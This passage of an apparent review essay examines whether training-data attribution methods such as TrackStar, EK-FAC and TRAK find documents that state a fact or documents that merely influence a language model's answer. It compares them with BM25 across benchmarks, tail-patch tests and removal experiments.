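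It is also hard to decide how weak evidence can be and still count as support. A biography of another man called Alemayehu is weak evidence that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. If a test accepted every document that made the answer more likely, "support" would mean nearly the same thing as "influence", and the test could no longer show whether the two differ.

Chang and colleagues print the top passage for ten randomly chosen queries, and these passages suggest that looser labels would explain only some of the mismatch. One passage states its fact. A generous reader might also accept a text about a "Thompson River artist" and Canadian First Nations as evidence that the Thompson River is in Canada. Most of the others are about a different person or thing, or give no evidence for the answer. Ten queries are too few to estimate a rate.

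### A benchmark that changes the documents to find

*DATE-LM* seems to offer direct evidence that shared wording causes the gap. Its researchers first reran the older benchmark on real facts with 285 queries, ten supporting examples for each and 5,000 irrelevant examples. They then made their own factual task, designed to remove the advantage of shared words. These are the results for Pythia-1b, a model with about 1 billion parameters:

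| Method | Recall@50, older benchmark | MRR, older benchmark | Recall@50, new task | MRR, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.305 | 0.771 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.226 | 0.350 | 0.493 | 0.836 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.466 | 0.768 |
| EK-FAC | 0.132 | 0.197 | 0.465 | 0.766 |

BM25 moves from first place to last by Recall@50. The paper's conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines on the new task is too strong. On Pythia-1b, the dot product and EK-FAC have a slightly lower MRR than BM25. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dot product does worse than BM25 on both measures, with a Recall@50 of 0.226 against 0.313 and an MRR of 0.303 against 0.826. Gradient cosine has the highest Recall@50 on that model, at 0.626, but plain similarity of hidden states reaches 0.625.

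More importantly, the new task changes what a method has to find. The researchers chose 20 answers, such as "Microsoft" and "piano", and collected short prompts that each answer completes. They held out 10% of the prompts for testing. In half of the remaining prompts for each answer, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so that "Google" might replace "Microsoft". After fine-tuning on this text, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer to held-out prompts. The queries are the held-out prompts that it answered this way in all five runs.

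In one example, the training text gives Canada instead of Italy as the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created. Given the query "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", the model also answers Canada instead of Italy. The documents to find appear to be the training examples with the same replacement, such as the one about the cheese. The cheese example doesn't entail anything about where Ferrero died, so it is not a supporting document, but it probably helped teach the model to write "Canada" where "Italy" belongs.

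Gradient products favour examples with the same answer, even when they are about something else. The older benchmark counts such examples as distractors, but the new task counts them as correct results. BM25 also loses an advantage on the new task, because a sentence about cheese and one about a death share few words. The reversal is good evidence that the choice of documents can decide which method looks better, but it does not show that gradient-based scores find documents that state a fact.

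The size of the target set also differs. The training data contain 2,473 examples for the 20 answers, or about 62 altered examples per answer. A method can easily find one of 62, which helps explain why BM25 still has an MRR of 0.771. If Recall@50 measures the share of altered examples found, a method whose top 50 results were all altered examples would still average only about 0.8.

The rerun may also disadvantage gradient-based scores. The researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence by filling in the blank, to suit models that predict text from left to right. If that instruction appeared in every query and training example, it would make all the gradients more alike, and the methods in the table don't use TrackStar's correction for shared templates.

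### Rewording the questions

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measures how far text search depends on shared words, but in a different task, matching an answer to the passage it should cite. BM25 ranked the right passage first for 89% of the answers in the half that shared the most words with their sources, and for 49% in the other half. In the quarter with the least overlap, BM25 ranked it first for 30% of answers, and the best language model tested did so for 53%.

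Li and colleagues tested rewording directly on facts that models had learned in training. They continued the training of nine language models on their invented articles and paraphrases, then asked short questions that the training text did not include. For each response, a method had to find the source article or a valid paraphrase of it. The table compares the best of eleven text-search methods with a ranker that the researchers trained to match responses to sources. The figures are Recall@10, averaged over the nine models:

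| Form of the question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Placed in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Content words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The text-search figures overstate how well text search would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best method for each model and each form of question, which nobody could do so well in real use. On Qwen3-8B, a method called BGE-base found 43.1% of the sources when it searched with the original question and the answer, but 16.6% after the researchers replaced the question's content words. Searching with the answer alone then found 43.0%.

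Every method's score fell to a low level on indirect questions. The responses may explain some of this drop, because a model that misunderstands an indirect question may give an answer that no article supports. The study leaves out BM25 and gradient-based scores. It shows that text search becomes unreliable when wording changes, but a gradient-based score might become just as unreliable, since the query's wording affects its gradient too.

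When Chang and colleagues reworded their own prompts, with two more templates for each relation, they measured support as well as the tail-patch effect:

| Prompt | MRR, BM25 | MRR, TrackStar | Tail-patch, BM25 | Tail-patch, TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... was born in the city of:" | 0.592 | 0.365 | +0.41% | +0.90% |
| "... was born in" | 0.617 | 0.331 | +0.57% | +1.16% |
| "The birthplace of ... is" | 0.603 | 0.299 | +0.22% | +0.79% |

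With all three wordings, BM25 found supporting sentences more reliably, while TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability at least twice as much as BM25's. TrackStar's MRR fell with both new wordings and BM25's rose slightly, so the gap between them widened. The mismatch therefore does not depend on one template. Relabelling the sentences would also not change the tail-patch results for BM25 and TrackStar, because those results do not depend on the support labels.

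However, these prompts do not test the kind of variation that lowered BM25's performance on the invented facts. All three contain the entity's name, and BM25 gives the most weight to rare words such as names. Changing "was born in" to "the birthplace of" has little effect on its performance as long as the name and the answer stay the same. A harder test would refer to the entity by another name or a description, and would also accept supporting sentences that do so.

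Exact word matching probably doesn't fully explain BM25's lead, since Gecko, which compares meaning, also scored far above TrackStar, with an MRR between 0.579 and 0.620 across the three wordings. But Gecko can also use a repeated name, and it was scored against the same labels, which favour sentences that contain both names.

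## Does adding or removing the documents change the answer?

Only changing the training data can show whether a document influenced an answer, however good the labels are. If documents that don't state a fact shape the answer, removing them should make the answer worse even when every document that states the fact remains. If the influence scores miss the documents that state the fact, removing those documents should worsen the answer most. If a benchmark labels the wrong documents, removing the labelled ones should have little effect, because the model learned the fact from others.

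### What one extra training step measures

The tail-patch test adds a document instead of removing one. TracIn's approximation for a single step therefore applies to it directly. If a small step of size η on document z changes the finished model's parameters from θ to θ′, the loss on the query q becomes approximately

L(q, θ′) ≈ L(q, θ) − η ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

TrackStar ranks documents by a corrected version of the gradient product in this formula, computed at the same checkpoint, while BM25 and Gecko use no gradients. The test therefore measures roughly the quantity that TrackStar was built to estimate, so part of TrackStar's lead may only show that it estimates that quantity well.

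The test is still a real intervention, because the researchers train the model and measure what happens. In that sense, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) is right to say that the test measures a "direct, causal impact". But the test measures the impact of giving one more copy of the document to a model that has finished training.

The size of the change also depends on how sure the model already is. Chang and colleagues report changes in probability, and a small fall in the loss raises the answer's probability p by about p times that fall. If the answer is a single token, the query's gradient also contains the factor 1 − p. The change is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. An equally well-matched document moves an answer about 25 times as far at 0.5 as at either extreme. Every method is tested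 on the same queries, so this does not favour any method on a given query, but answers with probabilities near 0.5 dominate the average.

### Choosing the best of millions

TrackStar's documents have another advantage over the annotated supporting sentences. TrackStar picks ten sentences out of 19.6 million for their large predicted effect, while the annotated sentences are included because they state the fact, regardless of their effect.

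Suppose that a training step on a sentence that doesn't state the fact changes the answer's probability by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that supporting sentences raise the probability by 0.4 points on average. If a method could identify the ten most helpful of 19.6 million other sentences, those ten would raise the probability by about 0.5 points on average, more than the supporting sentences do, even though sentences that don't state the fact have an average effect of zero.

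The effect of those ten sentences would be real, since the test measures it separately. The comparison shows that some of the many other sentences have more effect than a typical supporting sentence, but not that they would have the same effect in another training run. If part of a sentence's effect is specific to one set of parameters, a ranking from that checkpoint will select for it and a test on the same checkpoint will confirm it. Ranking sentences with one model and testing them on another, trained with a different random seed, would remove this advantage. Chang and colleagues report no such test.

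### What the criticism leaves unexplained

TrackStar's corrections raise the result, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the removal of noise. This improvement suggests that the result doesn't depend only on having a large gradient product, because the plain dot product should then do best.

The rise has several possible causes. Compressing the gradients to 65,536 numbers adds errors, and large gradients can turn those errors into high scores. The first-order formula is also less accurate for documents with large gradients. Doubling the gradient's length doubles the predicted fall in the loss but quadruples the next term in the expansion, which the formula leaves out.

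The training algorithm may also explain some of the gain. Adafactor divides each entry of the gradient by √V before taking a step, which resembles one of TrackStar's corrections. In its standard form, it also caps the size of each update. If Chang and colleagues kept that cap, documents with very large gradients would lose much of their advantage in the test, as they do when TrackStar scales gradients to unit length. The corrections would then be less independent of the test than they appear. This would not explain the gain from R, the stand-in for the Hessian, which raised the result from 0.65 to 0.85 points when added to unit scaling.

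TrackStar's lead also holds at the very top of its list. The table gives the average rise in percentage points when the researchers count only the first one, three, five or ten sentences for each fact:

| Sentences counted | TrackStar | T-REx annotations | BM25 | Gecko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | +1.90 | +0.89 | +0.81 | +0.94 |
| First 3 | +1.40 | +0.71 | +0.59 | +0.59 |
| First 5 | +1.18 | +0.61 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
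| First 10 | +0.90 | +0.52 | +0.41 | +0.31 |

TrackStar's top-ranked sentence has 2.1 times the effect of the first annotated sentence, and the ratio falls to 1.7 for ten sentences. TrackStar therefore does not lead only because BM25 runs out of supporting sentences and its top ten includes others. These ratios do not resolve the objection about selection, which applies most strongly to the top-ranked sentence.

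The split between facts the model gets right and wrong gives a more mixed result, especially when it includes the other methods:

| Sentences chosen by | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 | 2.1 |
| T-REx annotations | +0.32 | +1.10 | 3.4 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 | 2.2 |
| Gecko | +0.21 | +0.54 | 2.6 |
| Plain dot product | +0.24 | +0.61 | 2.5 |

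Every method does better on the facts that the model gets wrong. Chang and colleagues conclude that the probabilities of those answers are easier to raise, because the pattern also appears for BM25 and Gecko, which don't depend on the model. But the annotated sentences gain the most, as we would expect from saturation. A tail-patch test at earlier checkpoints, before the model had learned the facts, could show whether supporting sentences ever had the larger effect.

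### Comparing the test with retraining

Some researchers have checked whether one extra step predicts the results of retraining. They usually measure this with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. To compute it, researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up an attribution method's scores for the documents in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, so 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly and 0 means it does no better than chance.

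*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a way to store gradients in less space, compares the two tests on GPT-2, a small language model. It reports that methods with a higher LDS also tend to have higher tail-patch results, except for RepSim, which ranks documents by the similarity of their hidden states. Because RepSim, like BM25 and Gecko, uses no gradients, the agreement supports using the tail-patch test to choose between gradient-based methods, but not to compare them with a search engine. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* also retrained a model without its top-ranked samples and judged the tail-patch score a meaningful measure, but for open-ended text rather than facts.

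Even the better methods predict the results of retraining only moderately well. In *LoRIF*'s experiments on GPT-2, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39, TrackStar 0.26 and the plain dot product 0.06. *LoRIF* also measured the effect of removing single examples on a task with only 1,024 training examples. This took 50 pairs of training runs to separate an example's effect from chance differences between runs. The new method's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, one document's effect would usually be far too small to measure this way.

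### The removal experiment of 2023

Park and colleagues removed documents in large groups. They used the benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues had built from Wikipedia sentences, and a model with 300 million parameters called mT5-small. They selected 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then fine-tuned it again from the same starting point after removing one of three sets from the 1,560,453 training examples:

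| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy, text | Fall in accuracy, chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% | 12% |
| All annotated supporting examples | 10,780 | 12% | 16.5% |

The paper's text and chart disagree on two of the results, but the order is the same in both. The examples TRAK chose affected the model's answers most, although TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding supporting examples, with an MRR of 0.42 against 0.77. More surprisingly, the model still answered most of the questions after every example labelled as stating the fact was removed.

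Park and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference. The labels may contain errors, though they doubt that errors alone could explain so large a difference. The model may combine facts, learning which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Or it may learn from the form of a sentence. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it infer that a person from Korea is Korean. They therefore attribute TRAK's low MRR to the benchmark.

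The comparison is uneven because the experiment removed about 7,000 more examples with TRAK than with the annotations. The baseline is also a problem. Park and colleagues measured each fall in accuracy from 100%, because they had chosen only facts that the original fine-tuned model answered correctly. Another model trained on the same data with a different seed will miss some of those facts by chance. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment, models trained on all the data averaged 86%. If the 2023 models varied as much, about 14 points of every fall came from the choice of facts rather than the removal. TRAK's fall would then be about 20 points, and the other two would be close to zero.

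### The repeat in 2026

Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark and model but removed the same number of examples for every method. They cycled through the facts, removing the next-ranked example for each, until they had removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 in total. The largest number equals the number of annotated supporting examples for their 50 facts, about 230 per fact, and is only 0.7% of the training data. For each set chosen by a gradient-based method, they retrained the model with eight random seeds and compared each result with a model trained on all the data with the same seed.

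They tested the methods in their published form and with the negative log-odds. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns describe the largest removal:

| Examples removed | 2,000 | 5,000 | 11,522 | Share of supporting examples removed | Fall on other facts with the same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, published | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
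| EK-FAC, published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Plain dot product, published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Plain dot product, log-odds and top ten tokens | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Annotated supporting examples | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

Using the log-odds as the loss increased the effect of every method at every size. TRAK's fall grew from 8 to 40 points at the largest size. EK-FAC's grew from 30 to 46 with both the new loss and the selection of the top ten tokens, though the selection added only two points. The published scores had therefore missed many influential examples. This supports the view that errors in the scores matter, but the corrected lists still contained only about a quarter of the supporting examples.

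Removing every annotated supporting example lowered accuracy by 9 points. Removing BM25's set, which contained three quarters of those examples, lowered it by 15. These two results are less certain than the others because they come from three seeds at the largest size and one or two at the smaller sizes. All the results also depend on the same 50 facts. If a removal makes the model forget 40% of them, another sample of 50 could easily give a result seven points higher or lower. Neither problem is large enough to explain the difference between 9 and 46.

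This design avoids one weakness of the tail-patch test. Yu and colleagues scored the examples with one fine-tuned model and measured how removing them affected eight others. The selected examples therefore mattered in training runs that were not used to compute the scores.

Yu and colleagues' own version of TRAK did not reproduce the strong 2023 result. Removing the examples selected by its published form lowered accuracy by only 8 points, or about 22 measured from 100%, compared with 34 in the original. They used a single model for the scores instead of averaging over ten, removed fewer examples and left formatting tokens out of the loss. They did not test which of these changes explained the smaller drop.

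### What the removed examples taught

The last column of the table shows that removing EK-FAC's choices for the 50 facts also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other newly learned facts with the same relations. On facts with different relations, no removal changed accuracy by more than 4 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the lists of influential examples include some that teach the model what kind of answer a relation takes.

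The loss on the 50 chosen facts was still about three times as large, so the examples did more than teach the relation. They might have taught the individual facts or made particular answers more likely. If the removed examples for a person born in Paris were mostly about other people born in Paris, the model would also get worse at recalling those people's birthplaces. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to compare facts that share an answer with facts that share only a relation, but they do not report that comparison.

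*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) directly tests a related effect. It first trained models to respond to several forms of request, using either capital cities paired with the wrong countries or facts about currencies. It then trained all the models on the same plain statements about new capitals. Both kinds of earlier training made the models much better at giving the new capitals when asked. An example that is false or about another relation can therefore help a model answer a question, because it teaches the model how to produce what it has learned from other documents.

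A removal test can't easily distinguish documents that supply a fact from documents that teach the model how to answer a form of question. If researchers remove the examples that teach the form of question, the model may fail to answer even though the fact is still stored in its parameters. The removed examples would be influential by the definition used here, but they would not be the source of the fact.

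### Redundancy and hidden sources

A document can also be a source of a fact without having much influence on its own. Suppose that a model recalls a fact with probability

1 − 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number of supporting documents in its training data. Each document independently has a 30% chance of teaching the fact, and one success is enough.

| Supporting documents left | Probability of recall |
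|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9992 |
| 19 | 0.9989 |
| 10 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0 |

Removing one of the twenty documents lowers the probability by about 0.0003, while removing all twenty lowers it to zero. A perfect measure of single-document influence would score each document close to zero, even though the twenty documents are the only source of the fact. The scores would add up to about 0.007, far below the effect of removing the whole group. Park and colleagues note that most attribution methods define a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores.

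Redundancy can therefore explain why a supporting document ranks below one that merely names a similar person, if fewer documents do what the second one does. But redundancy alone can't explain why removing every annotated supporting example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. If those examples were the only source, accuracy should have fallen much further.

But the model may have had other sources for the fact. If the example also included seven unlabelled documents that state the fact, removing the twenty labelled ones would lower the probability from almost 1 to 0.918. In the experiment, such sources could be Wikipedia sentences that T-REx failed to annotate, or web pages that mT5 was trained on before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues chose facts that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning, but Akyürek and colleagues had warned that such a model may already rank the right answer a close second.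 It would then need only a little training on the relation to give that answer, and examples about other entities could provide that training.

Both removal experiments show that, in fine-tuning, examples the benchmark does not label as support can matter more than the ones it does. Their main limit is that they don't show a model could have learned the facts without any document that states them.

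### Removal during pretraining

Pretraining experiments address that question more directly. The replacement experiment of Nadkarni and colleagues showed that documents mentioning either of a fact's entities matter to learning it, including many that don't mention both. They also tried the opposite, moving documents that mention both entities from a later stretch of training to an earlier one. Accuracy on those facts at that earlier point rose above its original level but was still not perfect. Adding likely supporting documents therefore helps too, at least while the model is still learning.

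In a further experiment, they replaced documents that a search method had matched to multiple-choice questions. One method was BM25 and the other was DPR, which compares meaning. The table gives accuracy on questions that the model had recently learned to answer, averaged over three runs:

| Model and question set | Original data | Without BM25's documents | Without DPR's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
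| OLMo 2 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

BM25's documents mattered more than DPR's in all six cases, and removing them lowered scores by 13 to 42 points. A search formula that ignores the model can therefore find documents with a large effect on its answers. In most of the fine-tuning results, however, BM25's choices had a small effect. The difference may come from the stage of training, since a model near the start of pretraining has fewer other sources to draw on. It may also come from the questions or from how many documents the researchers replaced. The experiment didn't test a gradient-based set, so we can't tell whether TrackStar or EK-FAC would have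 found documents that mattered more.

Large removals may hurt the model simply because they leave it with less relevant text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) includes a control for this in an experiment that continued a model's pretraining on Persian text. Removing only the sentences that mention both a fact's subject and its object was not enough to make the model lose the fact. Removing text at the level of the subject, which was 8.50% of the Persian tokens, lowered accuracy much more. Removing 7.79% of the tokens at random, while keeping the evidence for the facts, barely changed accuracy.

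The control shows that the choice of text matters more than the amount. The researchers attribute the loss to missing evidence, such as facts spread over several sentences. But removing text about a subject also removes passages that describe it without stating the fact, so the result is consistent both with labels missing supporting documents and with other documents shaping the answer.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

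The evidence doesn't include pretraining runs that remove supporting and non-supporting top-ranked documents separately, in matched numbers. Fine-tuning is a poor substitute because the model may have already learned the facts in pretraining. Removing a method's whole list is not enough either, because the list mixes both kinds of document. EK-FAC's largest corrected set included 28% of the supporting examples, and nobody knows how much accuracy would have fallen if the researchers had left those examples in place.

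For each fact, researchers would need to find the supporting documents by careful reading as well as by automatic labelling. In one set of runs, they would remove some or all of these documents. In another, they would remove equally many highly ranked documents that don't support the fact, and in a third, equally many random documents of similar length. They would also need to test other facts with the same answer, to separate knowledge of the fact from a general preference for the answer. Rare facts would be the most informative, because a common fact could have far more supporting documents than a matched list could supply.

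A single training run could test many facts. Removing 100 documents for each of 1,000 facts would remove at most 100,000 of C4's 365 million passages, or less than 0.03%. Researchers could assign some facts to each kind of removal in one run and change the assignment in the next. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a much larger removal by Kandpal and colleagues, who took out 30% of a pretraining dataset and trained a model from scratch.

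If removing the non-supporting documents lowered the answer's probability about as much as removing the supporting ones, Chang and colleagues would be right that much of the mismatch is real. If only removing the supporting documents lowered it, the mismatch would come mainly from scores that rank those documents too low. If removing the labelled documents had little effect, but removing those found by careful reading made the model lose the fact, the mismatch would come from the labels, as Park and colleagues suspect.

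## Does the gap narrow with larger models and more familiar facts?

Weak models may answer from loose associations because they have not yet learned the facts. If so, the gap between the documents that state a fact and those that influence the model's answer should shrink as models improve. Chang and colleagues found some evidence that it does, but their largest model is small by current standards, and studies of larger models do not clearly show the same pattern.

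### Model size and training length

Chang and colleagues measured TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences at several points in the training of their models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. BM25's MRR is 0.592 regardless of the model, so the gap between the two methods narrowed.

Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on documents that state the facts. However, the gap is still wide at 8 billion parameters, where TrackStar's MRR is 0.365. A training step on an annotated supporting sentence also raises the answer's probability much less than a step on a passage TrackStar selects.

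On the full set of 1.2 million facts, accuracy was 16.3% for the smallest model, 28.0% for the middle one and 32.4% for the largest. The trend therefore comes from models that get at least two thirds of the facts wrong, and it may not continue in models that get most of them right.

The rise in MRR probably doesn't come simply from larger models knowing more facts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, MRR was slightly higher on facts it got wrong than on facts it got right. If knowing a fact made supporting sentences rank higher, we would expect the opposite. A larger model may instead represent names and relations more precisely, so that its gradients distinguish one person's birthplace from another's.

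The measured trend may also understate the effect of model size. As gradients were compressed less, results for the two smaller models had almost stopped improving by the size TrackStar uses, but results for the largest model were still improving. The largest model's MRR might be higher with less compression.

### How common the fact is

Close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten C4 passages state the fact when its entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages. For rarer facts, more of the top ten are partial matches. When the entities appear together in 10,000 or more passages, the share that state the fact falls again, and fewer of the top-ranked passages name the entities at all.

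The share is low for rare facts partly because few passages state them. If only two passages in C4 state a fact, even a perfect search can fill only two of the ten places with supporting passages, or 20%. A low share is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a rare fact from other documents. This limit can't explain the drop for very common facts, which should have enough supporting passages to fill the list.

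Chang and colleagues give two reasons for that drop. Some of the most common "facts" are faulty queries, such as the one about the country of "City". They also suspect saturation, because the model learns very common facts early in training.

The paper's example of saturation is the query about the Munich Symphony Orchestra. The model correctly answers Germany, but the document TrackStar ranked first, the listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra recording, mentions neither Munich nor Germany.

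The common fact here is that Munich is in Germany, but the query asks about the orchestra's country. A model that knows where Munich is can guess the answer without having read anything about the orchestra. If the model learned Munich's location early, the many pages that state it would now have small gradients, and a page about another orchestra named after a city could rank above them.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the benchmark of invented facts, where Yu and colleagues found that gradient-based methods recovered a smaller share of the supporting documents as the number of those documents grew. But a single example can't show how much of the drop comes from saturation. Repeating the analysis at earlier checkpoints would help, because support for very common facts should be high early in training and fall later if saturation is the main cause, but low throughout if faulty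 queries are.

### Larger models in two earlier studies

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found the answers to factual questions among the most influential documents less often for the larger of two models. They compared versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by influence for 40 factual questions. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer, using another language model to find candidates and checking them by hand.

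The answer appeared for 22 of 40 questions (55%) with the smaller model and 12 of 40 (30%) with the larger one. This goes against the trend Chang and colleagues report. If we treat the two sets of questions as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 46 percentage points. Chance alone would seldom produce such a drop, but its true size is very uncertain.

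Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger model's questions, which were much more obscure. One was about when the Beinecke Library opened. They had chosen questions so that each model got half of them right, which probably meant giving the larger model harder ones. Comparing results on the 16 questions that both models shared would be a fairer test of the effect of size, although a very small one.

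Obscure questions are a particular problem here because the researchers ranked only a sample of the training data. A supporting document outside the sample cannot appear in the top 500. Suppose the sample contained one in every 400 training documents. The chance that it included at least one supporting document would be about 92% for a fact stated in 1,000 documents, but only 22% for a fact stated in 100. An obscure fact would therefore be less likely to have a supporting document in the top 500, even if the model had learned it entirely from such documents. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem on C4 by scoring every passage.

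The study also gives a reason to doubt that general answering habits explain most of the influence on factual questions. For most pairs of factual questions, a document's influence on one was unrelated to its influence on the other, whereas for arithmetic questions of the same type, the two were often strongly related. However, the factual questions did not all follow a few templates, so shared wording was less likely to affect influence than it is with the T-REx prompts.

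*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It found that the top-ranked passages were more abstractly related to the query in larger models. One query was a school arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips. For the smallest model, a highly ranked passage came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure an elevator car. For the largest model, a highly ranked passage added up how many friends each of several girls has.

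For simple factual queries, the influential passages changed less with model size. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using", with the answer "the Consumer Price Index", the passages that Grosse and colleagues print for the smallest and largest models both state the fact. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 passages for such queries often contain the necessary information at every model size. They don't report how often, so we can't tell whether this became more common as the models grew.

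Grosse and colleagues' result for inflation is hard to reconcile with the drop in support that Chang and colleagues found for very common facts, since very many web pages must state how economists measure inflation. The two studies' methods differ in several ways that could matter. For example, Grosse and colleagues usually excluded from their examples passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. That filter would remove some accidental word matches.

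A mismatch involving word order seems to persist in large models. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", with the answer "George Washington", the top-ranked passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. With larger models, the phrasing of these passages varied more, but the office still came first.

To test this, Grosse and colleagues invented a country called Astrobia whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a high influence on the matching query, even when the wording differed. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence. Its influence didn't change when they deleted the phrase about the presidency, which suggests that only the name contributed.

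The reversed sentence states the fact just as clearly, so it is a supporting document that BM25 would find easily. Its low influence score would add to the gap. The score may be correct, if training on the sentence does little to help with the query. But Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions describe only small changes around the final parameters. A model could still learn to use facts in either order over a whole training run.

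### Influence that changes during training

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied how influence changes over a training run. They used a score that does not require the Hessian. Around each checkpoint, they sampled many slightly different sets of parameters, w, and measured whether the losses on two texts rose and fell together:

B(z, q) = −Cov[ L(z, w), L(q, w) ]

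Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the parameters that predict document z well also tend to predict query q well. Because of the minus sign, a negative score means z helps with q.

In the first experiment, a small network learned to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants before mammals from birds. Early on, training on a dog helped the network list a sparrow's features, because both are animals. Later, training on a dog made the network worse at listing them, because it was learning how mammals and birds differ.

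The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining. Removing an example for only a short part of training had the largest effect at the stage where the score had peaked, so the change in influence was not just a flaw in the score.

They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of open language models, although they studied kinds of token rather than facts. Among tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, influence began to grow after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 and then fell. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict each other very early in training but soon had the opposite effect.

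If facts behave in the same way, a score from the final checkpoint can miss a document that mattered earlier. An invented example with three checkpoints shows the problem. Positive numbers mean that the document helps:

| Document | Early | Middle | Final | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | +0.10 | +0.80 | +0.05 | +0.95 |
| Same template, different answer | +0.70 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
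| Loosely related page | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

At the final checkpoint, the loosely related page ranks first. Adding up the scores across checkpoints, as TracIn does, puts the supporting document first. But the document with the same template has a sum of zero, even though that document helped a great deal early on. Lee and colleagues point out that such a sum may correctly describe a document's total effect while hiding its effect at a particular stage.

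The same caution applies to the trend over training. TrackStar's MRR at a late checkpoint describes what would help the model at that point, so a higher value does not show that the model learned its facts mainly from supporting documents. The rise does suggest that saturation had not yet outweighed whatever was improving the rankings, at least in Chang and colleagues' average over all the facts.

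### A change in the model or in the score

TrackStar's MRR could rise with model size because larger models learn more from supporting documents, or because their gradients make those documents easier to find. The trend alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The ranked Wikipedia sentences also may not have been in the training data.

The inflation query shows how much the choice of score can matter, even with the same model and training data. When Grosse and colleagues used only the upper or only the lower layers of their largest model, the top-ranked passage mentioned the Consumer Price Index. When they used only the middle layers, the top passage discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income, but didn't mention the index.

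Different scores can also suggest opposite trends with size. In the factual task of *DATE-LM*, gradient cosine found more of the target examples with Llama-3.1-8B than with Pythia-1b, while the plain dot product found fewer. The two models differ in more than size, and the targets did not state the queried facts, so this is not a direct test of support.

Larger models can also make influence harder to estimate. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, and attributed this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian at that scale. Such errors could have contributed to the drop that Ruis and colleagues saw with their larger model.

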